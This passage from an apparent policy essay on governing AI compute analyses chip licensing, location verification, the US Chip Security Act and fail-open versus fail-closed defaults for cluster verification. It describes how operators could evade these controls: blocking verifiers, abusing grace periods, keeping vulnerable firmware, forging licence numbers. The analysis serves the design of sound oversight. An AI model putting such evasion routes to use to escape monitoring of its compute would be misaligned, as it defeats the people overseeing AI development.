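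The speed of the penalty also varies. A power plant's reported emissions rise, and a cash register locks, without any official having to accuse anyone. An official must decide that a captain's reports are inadequate before the ship is ordered back to port. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council about 15 months after inspectors lost access to the bombed sites, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a punishment.

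## What do proposals for governing AI chips say about a chip that goes silent?

Researchers have proposed AI chips that would stop working when their permission ran out. Ukrainian cash registers work in much the same way, locking themselves without an order when the tax server hasn't received their records for too long. US lawmakers are considering a milder rule that would help the government find smuggled chips but leave them running.

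### A licence that arrives before the chip needs it

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unspent licence from a regulator. Aarne et al. and Kulp et al. proposed the idea, and Petrie turned it into a detailed design in 2024. The licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, the number of clock cycles it may run, and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

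The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts up, or has used its allowance, it looks in its own memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature is the regulator's.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter, and starts work.
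4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.
5. If it finds no valid licence, it sends an error message and refuses to compute.

The chip already holds everything it needs for these checks, so no verifier has to be running at that moment. The regulator could have sent the licence a week earlier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) allows for delivery on physical media, so the regulator could also send the licence on a disk or memory stick to a site with no Internet connection.

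The same steps make the chip fail closed, because it starts out disabled and only a valid licence enables it. An operator who blocks the regulator's messages also blocks its own licences. The chip doesn't need to distinguish between an outage, a refusal and a cut cable, because all three leave it without a licence. Until its allowance runs out, though, the chip is fail-static and keeps running, like a machine on a lease.

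O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also describe a fail-closed default, in which chips can perform operations only if they have a licence. They see this as an option for less trusted parties, or for the future if the risks justify it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues add a milder option, in which a chip that has used up its budget slows down severely instead of shutting down. That would give an honest operator time to save its work. The slowdown has to be drastic, because 100,000 chips at a tenth of their normal speed can do as much work as 10,000 chips at full speed.

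Offline licensing still requires a live check, but moves it earlier, because Petrie's rule against hoarding requires attestation before the regulator issues new licences. If the verifier is down, the current licence still works but the next one may be late. The regulator therefore has to let each chip hold enough spare licences to last through an ordinary outage, and a dishonest operator can use those spares too.

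### Power cuts and spare fuses

In Petrie's basic design, losing power is more serious than losing contact with the regulator, because a chip that switches off loses whatever remains of its current licence. Suppose a chip has one licence in use and two in storage, each good for six days. If the power stays on, it can run for up to 18 days without hearing from the regulator, but three power cuts in one afternoon would use up all three licences. An enemy who could interrupt both the electricity and the delivery of licences could therefore stop a cluster long before its licences were due to expire. To save the unused part of a licence, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner can't.

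The chip also needs a record of used licences that the owner can't erase. Petrie suggests eFuses, which are fuses that the chip can blow only once. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds available. If it has 50 and blows one for each licence, each licence has to last about 37 days on average to cover five years, and an operator that went silent could then keep using the chip for over a month. Seven-hour licences would limit unchecked computation far better, but they would need more than 6,000 fuses over the same period.

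For chips without secure memory, Petrie offers a variant that needs a response from the regulator every time the chip starts. The chip generates a request containing random data, the owner forwards it to the regulator, and the regulator signs it and sends it back. This stops anyone from reusing a licence. But during an outage, every chip that restarts stays off, as it would if it needed a decryption key from an unreachable server.

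An operator can also use silence to break the mechanism itself. The chip won't load firmware older than a minimum version, and each update can raise that minimum. If a version has a security hole, the manufacturer can fix it in the next one and tell owners to update. An operator that ignores the instruction can keep a chip at the old minimum and load the flawed version at any time. Physical attacks are also possible. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware-based licensing as low in tamper resistance, so its fail-closed default is only as reliable as the code that halts the chip.

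### A supervisor sealed in with the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would be harder to tamper with. In the design Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, each AI chip would sit in a sealed box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could enforce an agreed rule and prove to outsiders that the chip had followed it, without revealing the owner's data.

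One such rule is a cap on the computation used to train a single model. When a chip sends an intermediate result to another chip, its supervisor attaches a receipt for the operations that produced it, and the next supervisor adds its own. Anyone with the finished model's receipts can trace them back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the operations. If a run is about to exceed the cap, the hardware stops it.

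A cap like this doesn't depend on contact with a regulator, because the count travels with the data. Al Ramiah and colleagues' description of the flexHEG doesn't specify what the device does when it loses contact. That would depend on the rule in its supervisor. A fixed cap would continue to hold, while a licensing rule would stop the chip when its licence ran out. Contact is still needed to catch an operator who splits one large run into many small ones, each below the cap, because somebody has to compare records from different machines.

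No one can buy a flexHEG yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the research to take several years and consider the date of deployment uncertain.

### Measuring location by delay

A location check tests only whether a chip is still where its owner is allowed to keep it. In the delay-based version, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and times how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in other places can narrow the area further. Engineers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

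An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look nearer unless someone has extracted the chip's signing key. A quick answer therefore clears a chip of suspicion, while a slow answer proves little and a missing answer proves nothing. A smuggler doesn't need to fake a chip's location and can just leave the chip disconnected.

Many silent chips will be broken, switched off or in storage. As a made-up example, suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 chips abroad, and on a given day 1% of them are off for innocent reasons and another 500 are silent because they were smuggled. The manufacturer would see about 1,500 silent chips, a third of them smuggled. It should be able to tell the two groups apart over time, because an owner can switch a stored chip back on or show a broken one to an inspector, but can't produce a chip that it has sold to a smuggler.

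What happens to the owner of a silent chip depends on the rule that accompanies the location check, and without a consequence for the owner, the check fails open. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could allow authorities to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. Petrie proposes that a regulator stop issuing licences for chips that an inspector finds missing.

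### Monitored data centres under a treaty

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to apply these tools worldwide, so that governments could halt the training of dangerously powerful models. A national regulator or a treaty body would set limits on computation and issue licences. Chips would check in from time to time, over a network or through people who carry the requests. The regulator or treaty body could approve requests automatically in normal times, but refuse if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, its owner had links to a banned group, or export rules had changed.

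Their scheme is much less definite about monitoring buildings. To enforce a limit on how many chips an operator may connect, it lists on-site audits, surveillance cameras, cable inspections, tamper-resistant enclosures and logs of how the chips communicate. It gives no rule for a camera that stops working or a log with a gap. A treaty body that relied on those tools alone would be in the IAEA's position in Iran, unable to confirm compliance or show a violation. It could gain some leverage by withholding the operator's next licence until the operator had repaired the camera and let inspectors in.

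### The US Chip Security Act

The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which covers advanced AI chips exported from the United States and aims to catch smugglers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill six days later (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

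The requirement has since loosened. An early version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. An August 2025 House draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It keeps the one-year deadline but calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable.

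That text allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or physical, including periodic audits at the customer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a 12 November 2026 MIT Technology Review report that gives three options: facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. A company attestation here is a statement signed by a company, not by a chip. Rehman notes that one mechanism is enough and that the Commerce Department chooses which.

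Silence means something different under each option. With inspections, a chip is normally silent between visits, and Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" visits rather than random ones, which would give an owner time to prepare. With company attestations, only the owner reports to the government. With signals, a GPU would report its location when it came online. A chip that stayed offline would never report, and one that a smuggler moved after it reported might not report again until it reconnected.

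The Act would reveal where chips are but would not allow anyone to disable a diverted one, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes a duty for chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. TechRadar's account of the early version includes a duty to report disabled tracking. The Act would therefore fail open, since a missed signal would lead at most to a report to the government while the chip kept computing.

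Stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down, may come later. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examined a draft that postponed them until after a feasibility study and left open what would happen to users who faked their location signals.

The committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the House bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* begins with an assessment of which mechanisms could work. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

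Support grew that month because of a scandal over NVIDIA's links to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that US authorities were investigating for suspected smuggling. Congress was still considering the measures on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

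On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* notes that it sends no data directly to NVIDIA and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. If a chip disappears from a customer's list, NVIDIA may learn of it only from the customer or from a site visit.

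Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, wants a stricter rule. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He has since told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he will propose licences for operating advanced GPUs, which each chip would have to verify before it could connect. An outage would prevent restarted chips from connecting if they had to contact a server to verify the licence, but not if they could check a stored one.

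### Is it a kill switch?

Opponents use the term "kill switch" for a mechanism that can stop a chip remotely. They worry that an attacker could take control of it, and that the government in charge of it could use it against a foreign customer. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for sale in China. NVIDIA replied publicly that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them.

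Some critics raise the same objection to location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required features would weaken the systems that use the chips, including those of US allies. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, backdoors and tracking could both make overseas customers lose trust in NVIDIA.

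Supporters reply that finding a chip is different from stopping it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, describes location verification as a technology that works "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". This is a good answer for the Act itself, since an attacker who took over a location service would learn where chips are but would have no command to shut them off. But a foreign buyer has some reason to see tracking as a first step, because O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivation as a use for location reports and Foster already has a licensing bill in mind.

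The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed it. Trade associations have also demanded global validation before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Still, a prototype on a few H100s can't show how many false alarms hundreds of thousands of chips would cause during a network failure. A gradual rollout could measure that before any penalty depended on it.

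Offline licensing needs a separate defence because its purpose is to stop chips. It has no off command either, so an attacker can stop a cluster only by blocking new licences until the old ones run out, and the operator can see how much time is left. If someone steals the regulator's private key, the obvious danger is that unlicensed chips will run, not that licensed ones will stop.

A thief with that key could still disable chips indirectly. Each chip accepts only licence numbers higher than the last one it used. If the thief forged a licence with an enormous number and got a chip to load it, the chip would then reject every genuine licence because its number would be too low. The designers could prevent this by having the chip reject any number far above the previous one.

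Protecting a customer from the regulator is harder. Al Ramiah and colleagues regard the power to refuse renewals, even for chips already in use, as the purpose of the system. Petrie argues for accepting this power on commercial grounds, because licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, but a buyer who can get unrestricted chips elsewhere has little reason to agree.

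Petrie also suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or that the chip accept a licence signed by, say, two-thirds of them. He proposes this as protection against a stolen key, but it would also limit what one government could do alone. If a chip needed signatures from all three of its regulators, any one of them could stop it, by accident or on purpose. If each were available 99% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would be available only 97% of the time. If the chip needed only two of the three signatures, enough regulators would be available 99.97% of the time, and no single regulator could stop it. Two regulators could still agree to stop the third country's chips, and a country with no regulator in the group would have no protection.

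## Which default should a regulator of AI clusters choose?

A regulator should choose a fail-static default with a time limit. When it can no longer verify machines, it should immediately refuse new ones, let those that have already passed keep running until the limit expires, and use that time to find out what went wrong. If nobody restores verification by then, the machines should stop, training first and then the services people use. The details depend on the regime, because an export control has to work in another country and a treaty between rivals has to work without a court.

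### Four things "closed" could mean

"Fail closed" could mean that the chip stops itself. For example, a chip with an offline licence halts when the licence expires, without anyone ordering it to. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement that works in advance to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying wages.

Failing closed could also mean that the operator must stop the chip or face a penalty. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement after the event, such as fining data centres and seizing illicit chips, to collecting back taxes. A duty to stop works with today's hardware, but without verifiable attestation the regulator can't easily tell whether the operator obeyed. A separate electricity meter that the regulator can read would help, since 100,000 busy chips use a lot of power.

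A milder version lets the chips run but counts every unverified hour as the worst case, much as US power plants must do with missing emissions data. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁶ operations. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, a day without contact would count as about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 8.5% of the limit. That is roughly two and a half times what the chips would do in a day of real training, so the operator has a good reason to restore contact. This approach only works for limits on a quantity, because an outright ban on a kind of model has no total to add the missing hours to.

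A regulator could also respond to silence by inspecting the site while the machines keep running. The number of inspectors needed depends mostly on how reliable the connections are. Suppose a regulator watches 200 sites and each has a 1% chance of losing contact by accident in any month. That makes 24 inspections a year. If each takes two people a week, the total is 48 person-weeks, slightly more than one full-time inspector works in a year. At 10% a month, there would be 240 inspections, which would take about 11 inspectors. In practice the regulator would need more, because somebody has to be on call near every site.

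| Meaning of "closed" | Hardware | Law | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip stops itself | A licence check and a meter that the owner can't tamper with | Power to require the mechanism, and a way to appeal against a refused licence | A small team to issue licences and guard the signing keys at all hours |
| The operator must stop it | Ordinary attestation, and preferably a separate power meter | A deadline for stopping, with fines or seizure | Investigators and lawyers |
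| Unverified hours count as the worst case | A reliable count of chips and their top speeds | A limit or a fee that the hours count towards | Auditors |
| Silence triggers an inspection | Signed logs on the chips, so that inspectors have something to examine | A right to enter at short notice | Inspectors on call |

Of the four options, only a chip that stops itself takes the decision away from the operator. But this option needs hardware that doesn't yet exist at scale, and O'Gara and colleagues think its tamper protection may have to withstand attackers as capable as a state. A regulator that wants to start now has to use the other three.

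### What deters an operator when the check fails open

If the check fails open, a dishonest operator has only punishment to fear. Let *g* be its gain from a dark period, *q* the chance that the regulator recognises the outage as induced and punishes it, and *S* the penalty. The threat deters an operator that cares only about its average profit if

*q* × *S* > *g*

We can estimate *g* roughly from the price of computing. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $190 million. An operator that spends this much on a forbidden run presumably expects to gain roughly that much, so we can suppose *g* is $200 million.

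Suppose also that the regulator has a 50% chance of recognising the outage as deliberate, and then a 40% chance of proving it and collecting the penalty. That makes *q* 20%, so the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. Many companies couldn't pay that, and the owners of a small one could let it go bankrupt. Executives can be imprisoned even if the company can't pay, but a court will want stronger proof first.

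It may be easier to raise *q* than *S*. Reliable connections would help, because silence is stronger evidence of cheating when honest sites rarely lose contact. If *q* rose to 50%, a penalty of $400 million would be enough.

Large penalties make fail-open costly for honest operators too. If an honest operator has a 1 in 200 chance each year of paying a $1 billion fine for an outage it didn't cause, the expected cost is $5 million a year, which is more than the average cost of stopping its machines whenever an ordinary verifier goes down.

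An enforced stop removes most of the gain without proof of intent, because the operator can use only the time left on its leases. But it also lets outsiders halt the cluster by keeping the verifier down. Idling 100,000 H100s loses about $6.6 million a day in rent. The regulator can make such an attack harder by running several verifiers, and can make short attacks useless by allowing a grace period. With a 24-hour lease, the attacker has to keep every verifier down for most of a day before any running machine stops.

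### What false stops cost

A verifier that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. If 100,000 H100s stopped for exactly as long as the verifier did, the operator would lose 876,000 chip-hours. At $2.74 each, that is about $2.4 million, or 0.1% of the $2.4 billion cost of renting the chips for the year.

EconoTimes also gives a median advertised price of $3.53, at which the loss would be $3.1 million. The transaction price is probably the better guide, and it is close to the roughly $2.80 that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives for early 2026. Newer chips cost much more to stop. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives the rent of a B300 as $7.19 an hour in November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier. At the November price, a cluster of 100,000 B300s would lose $6.3 million.

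Stopping older chips has also become more expensive. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA said customers renewing multi-year rentals of its Hopper chips, which include the H100, were paying up to twice their original rate. The loss is still 0.1% of the rent whatever the price, which looks like a modest cost of regulation.

The loss is larger once restarts are included. A large training run saves its progress periodically, and an unexpected stop destroys all work since the last save. Suppose each interruption wastes an extra hour, half of it lost work and half restarting. If the verifier's 8.8 hours of downtime came in one block, the extra hour would raise the operator's loss from $2.4 million to $2.7 million. If the same downtime came as 100 outages of about five minutes that each stopped the run, the loss would be nearly $30 million.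 A grace period of even an hour or two would prevent all 100 stops.

A grace period only delays the effect of a long outage. A verifier could also average 8.8 hours of downtime a year by working perfectly for a decade and then failing for 88 hours. With a 24-hour lease, each H100 cluster would lose about 64 hours of work, worth $17.5 million. Fifty such clusters would lose nearly $900 million in the same week. Their customers couldn't easily move elsewhere, since every other provider that used the verifier would have stopped too. Spare capacity may be scarce even in normal times. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

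The rent also leaves out what customers lose when a service stops. Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026) reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission has cited academic estimates that computing services are worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. If a verifier failure stopped a tenth of that activity for two days, customers would lose services worth roughly $240 million to $710 million. Even this figure values a hospital's use of a model only at the price of the computing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks on AI infrastructure could do significant harm if essential services come to run on it, and a fail-closed verifier would be an obvious target for such an attack.

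A regulator should therefore pay more attention to the longest outage it can expect, and to how many clusters that outage would affect, than to the average availability promised in a contract.

### A graded rule

A graded rule could work as follows for a cluster of 100,000 chips with a limit of 10²⁶ operations. The hours are illustrative, and a regulator would adjust them to the cluster's size.

1. When checks stop, no new or restarted machine may join without a valid result. Running machines continue on their 24-hour leases, subject to a rolling cap on dark time. Every hour since the last successful check counts towards the limit at the chips' top speed.
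2. Within an hour, the regulator finds out whether other sites have also lost contact. It uses its own test connections for this, and doesn't rely on the operator's account.
3. If only one site is silent, the operator tries a backup connection. By the sixth hour, an inspector is on the way with a portable verifier. The leases don't get any longer unless the machines pass a new check.
4. If the verifier has failed for everyone, the regulator can extend existing leases to 72 hours in total. It signs the extension with keys that it keeps away from the verifier, and inspectors visit a random sample of sites in the meantime.
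5. When the leases or the extension run out, training stops. Machines that serve users may continue for up to another week in small groups, unless the operator has refused an inspection or the inspectors have found tampering.
6. After that week, everything without a new result stops.

Like an offline licence, the extension is a small signed file, so the regulator can still deliver it when the verifier is unreachable. It would contain no new evidence about the machines, which makes it a limited form of fail-open. A dishonest operator could use all 72 hours, enough time for its cluster to reach about 10% of the limit.

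The rule has to state the maximum extension from the start. A regulator whose own verifier has just failed will come under heavy pressure to waive the deadline, as Russia's tax service waived its cash-register rule in 2017. Operators who expect a waiver have an incentive to want a larger outage.

With current chips, a regulator would have to carry out the last two steps by ordering the operator to stop or by withholding any keys the workload needs. Chips that can stop themselves could later enforce the same timetable, with the rest of the rule unchanged.

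### Three outages under four defaults

The table compares the defaults in three events: a verifier crash lasting ten hours, a cable cut that isolates one site for three days, and an attack in which a rival state blocks the verifier for 14 days. The losses are the rent that one honest cluster of 100,000 H100s would miss out on. They are based on the assumptions that fail-closed machines stop at once, other machines had just renewed when the outage began, and half the chips train models while the other half serve users. They exclude restarts and harm to customers.

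| Default | Ten-hour verifier crash | Three-day cable cut at one site | Fourteen-day attack on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | No loss, and a cheat gets 10 unchecked hours | No loss, and a cheat gets 3 unchecked days | No loss, and a cheat gets 14 unchecked days |
| Fail-closed | $2.7 million | $20 million | $92 million |
| Fail-static with a 24-hour lease | None | $13 million | $85 million |
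| Graded rule | None | Almost none if an inspector can check the machines within a day | $49 million, or very little with a working on-site verifier |

The verifier crash is the easy case because nobody at the cluster has done anything wrong and the service will probably be back within hours. Under fail-closed, every operator suffers a loss for the regulator's fault. Fail-static and the graded rule both avoid this, but operators still can't replace broken machines until the verifier returns, unless they have attested spares in advance.

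In the cable-cut case, the graded rule does better than a plain lease because it includes an inspection. A plain lease ends after a day whether or not the operator is honest. An inspector with a portable verifier can distinguish honest operators from dishonest ones, and at 28 checks a second the verifier could check 100,000 chips in an hour over the site's internal network. An honest operator gets new leases and keeps running. A dishonest one has to let the inspector find the altered software, hurriedly restore the approved software, or refuse entry and lose its machines. Restoring the software might hide the violation if the chips kept no log, so the signed logs matter as much as the visit.

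A storm, a war or a slow visa could keep inspectors from reaching the site within a day, leaving an honest operator with stopped machines. The operator can reduce this risk by paying for a second cable on a different route, which should be an easy decision when it could otherwise lose $6.6 million a day.

For honest operators, fail-open looks most attractive in the attack scenario, because a foreign state gains nothing by blocking the verifier. But every operator then goes unchecked for two weeks. At the usual rate, one cluster could reach 48% of the limit in that time, and the regulator would struggle to prove afterwards which operators had taken advantage. Under the graded rule, training would stop after three days and the remaining services after ten, so the attacker would still partly succeed. The regulator can prevent this only by ensuring that the machines can be verified some other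 way.

### Several verifiers, including one on site

Redundancy is the main defense against a strategic attack, but its value depends on how independent the verifiers are. If two verifiers are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each one's downtime, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year, nearly all of it due to that cause.

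The load-balanced copies of a verifier that the Confidential Computing Consortium recommends protect against a fire or a local network fault. They do less against a faulty policy that reaches every copy within seconds, like the one that crashed Google's authorisation service in 2025. A regulator's independent verifiers should run different software, use different network providers and preferably have different operators. Each also needs its own stored collateral, because three verifiers that all query NVIDIA's revocation service will all fail when that service does.

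More verifiers also give an attacker more places to obtain a false approval. If any one of three can renew a lease, a dishonest operator needs to corrupt only one. The regulator can instead require two of the three to agree, much as Petrie suggested for signing licences. If each verifier is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the regulator would be without two working verifiers for only about a minute and a half a year.

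The consortium warns that one customer's traffic can degrade a shared verifier for others, and recommends throttling or quotas. Without such limits, an operator that wanted a general outage might cause one by sending an enormous number of valid requests.

The regulator could keep its own sealed verifier in the data centre to check the chips over the internal network. This device would keep working when the cable is cut or every outside verifier is under attack. However, the operator always has physical access to it, and O'Gara and colleagues' warning about state-level attackers applies to it as much as to the chips. The regulator should therefore let it renew leases only for machines already admitted, and only for, say, two weeks without contact. The device should also keep a log that inspectors can collect. If an operator broke into it, the damage would be limited to one site and two weeks.

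Two weeks is still 48% of the limit, so the expiry of the device's authority doesn't by itself make the device safe. A regulator that doubted the seal might allow three days instead and send an inspector to renew the device in person. A device that is better protected against tampering can reasonably run longer without renewal.

### Gaming the grace period

A dishonest operator could abuse the grace period. The rolling cap stops it from doing so every day, but it can still use the allowance once. Worst-case counting discourages this when the operator is near its limit. If it has already used 92% of the limit, a day without verified attestation counts as another 8.5% and takes it over, so it can't use that day to finish a forbidden run unnoticed. An operator far below its limit has less to lose, so the chance of an inspection matters more for deterring it.

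The graded rule allows an operator 72 hours in a general outage but only 24 in a local one, which gives a cheating operator a reason to make a local outage look general, or even to attack the verifier. Making a local outage look general is difficult if the regulator runs its own test connections and can see that other sites are still reporting. Attacking the verifier is a serious crime with many victims, and having several independent verifiers makes it harder. Because of the random visits, an operator also can't count on going uninspected for those 72 hours.

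Some gaming will remain, because an operator that needs only a day of secret work, such as testing a stolen model, can still do it. Shorter leases are the only real remedy, but with them an outage will stop more machines run by honest operators.

### When each side blames the other

When the leases run out, the operator and the regulator may still be arguing about whether the verifier failed or the operator blocked it. The rule should therefore separate the stop from the penalty. The leases end at a fixed hour whoever caused the outage, so the regulator doesn't have to settle the blame until it wants to impose a fine.

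Good records would narrow the dispute. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a verifier to keep tamper-evident logs that link each decision to the policy behind it and record who approved each policy change. The verifier must also supply its decision history on demand. If a bad policy had caused a mass refusal, an investigator could prove it from these logs. But the verifier can't log a message that never arrived, so an investigator can't tell a cut cable from a firewall rule using the verifier's records alone. The investigator also needs the regulator's test connections and the chips' own signed logs, and should leave copies with a party that neither side controls.

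The regulator could also agree to compensate operators when its own verifier stops their machines. Paying $274,000 an hour for a stopped cluster of 100,000 H100s would give it a strong reason to keep a spare verifier. Compensation would also make it more expensive for a government to stop a company's machines and call it a technical fault. The rate should be somewhat below the market rent, because otherwise an operator with idle chips might welcome a stop.

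### Stopping training before services

A sudden stop would hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute, such as patients, customers and businesses that rely on a model. A chatbot's users would lose the service at once, but a regulator enforcing a training limit is mainly concerned with training runs, which can usually wait if the operator saves their progress before the leases end.

During an outage, the regulator can't see what the chips are doing, so it can't easily tell training from inference. One way to allow inference but not training is to limit how many chips can connect to one another. O'Gara and colleagues explain that training an advanced model requires very fast communication between chips, and that future hardware could enforce such a limit. When a chip's training lease ended, it could then connect only to a group large enough to serve a model but much too small to train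 a leading one. With today's chips, the regulator would have to either send an inspector to unplug cables or trust the operator.

Small groups of chips could still contribute to training. Some training methods have a model produce huge numbers of answers and then learn from them, and small groups could produce the answers. They might also cooperate slowly over an ordinary network. Both are good reasons to keep counting their hours and to end the exception after a week.

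If the regulator is mainly worried about what a finished model does, for instance because criminals are using it to break into computers, keeping services running allows the activity the regulator wants to stop. In that case the order should be reversed, with an exception for listed essential services. The list should be written before any outage, because every operator will say that its service is essential.

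### Domestic licences, export controls and treaties

The graded rule fits a domestic licence best. The regulator can enter the building, question staff, fine the company and seize its chips, so *q* and *S* can both be high. According to O'Gara and colleagues, only a handful of developers work at the frontier, which keeps the number of inspections manageable. An order to the operator may be enough as a final step, and the country need not wait for chips that can stop themselves. The operator can also go to court if it thinks the regulator is using the verifier against it.

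An export control is harder to enforce because the chips are abroad. The exporting government may be unable to fine the owner, and its inspectors need the host country's permission to visit. Its strongest penalty is often to refuse future sales. That may deter a large cloud company that buys chips every year, but it won't deter a front company that places one order and disappears.

How long a grace period can safely last depends on what the export control is meant to prevent. If the aim is to keep chips from leaving the country, a day without verified attestation matters little, and the government could allow a week or more before it asks for an inspection. In November 2026, the United States announced a coming clampdown on data centres that give Chinese firms remote access to chips they can't buy, according to The Business Times. Location alone won't reveal this kind of access, because the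 chip stays where it should be while the wrong customer uses it. To enforce a rule like that, the government would need evidence about workloads and customers, with a grace period of hours or days.

Foreign buyers will resist a chip that another government can stop, as the kill-switch dispute shows. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that sufficiently reliable location reports might benefit these buyers in return, because the exporter might not need to extend its controls to more countries. Rolling back existing controls would be harder, and they think it might require extremely high confidence. Inspection and the loss of future sales are therefore the sensible response when an ordinary buyer's chips fail to report. Self-stopping chips make more sense for buyers who couldn't otherwise get chips.

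Under a treaty between rivals, penalties are weakest and the gains from cheating are largest. No court can fine a great power, and if a secret training run might bring a military advantage, *g* may be larger than any *S* the other side could impose, so fail-open would then deter nobody. The parties need an enforced stop more than a domestic regulator does, but they also have much more reason to fear one.

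The two sides could make it tolerable by making sure neither can use it alone. Each side could run one verifier and a neutral body could run a third, and renewal would need two of the three. Each side would still have to believe that the third body was neutral. Both could also help build the on-site verifiers and promise not to interfere with them, as the parties to the ABM Treaty did for the satellites used to verify compliance.

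A rival might also attack a treaty's verifier to hide its own work. The treaty could require both sides to stop training at the same hour in any general outage. A state that blocked the verifier would then halt its own declared clusters along with its rival's. This rule wouldn't deter a state with large undeclared clusters, or a third country that wanted to slow both sides down.

Silence is also more dangerous between rivals. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which each side suspects the other of breaking the rules and races ahead for fear of falling behind. A week of unexplained silence could start such a race even if nobody had cheated. The two sides should therefore agree on a channel for reporting faults and a date for the first joint inspection, both well before the leases end.

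The grace period may also have to be much shorter. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ operations as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, a tenth of the limit used so far. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do 35% of that in a day. If the parties allowed only 1% to go unchecked, the cluster could run for about 42 minutes after its last successful check. No inspector could arrive in that time, so a treaty with a ceiling that low would need on-site verifiers that both sides trusted.
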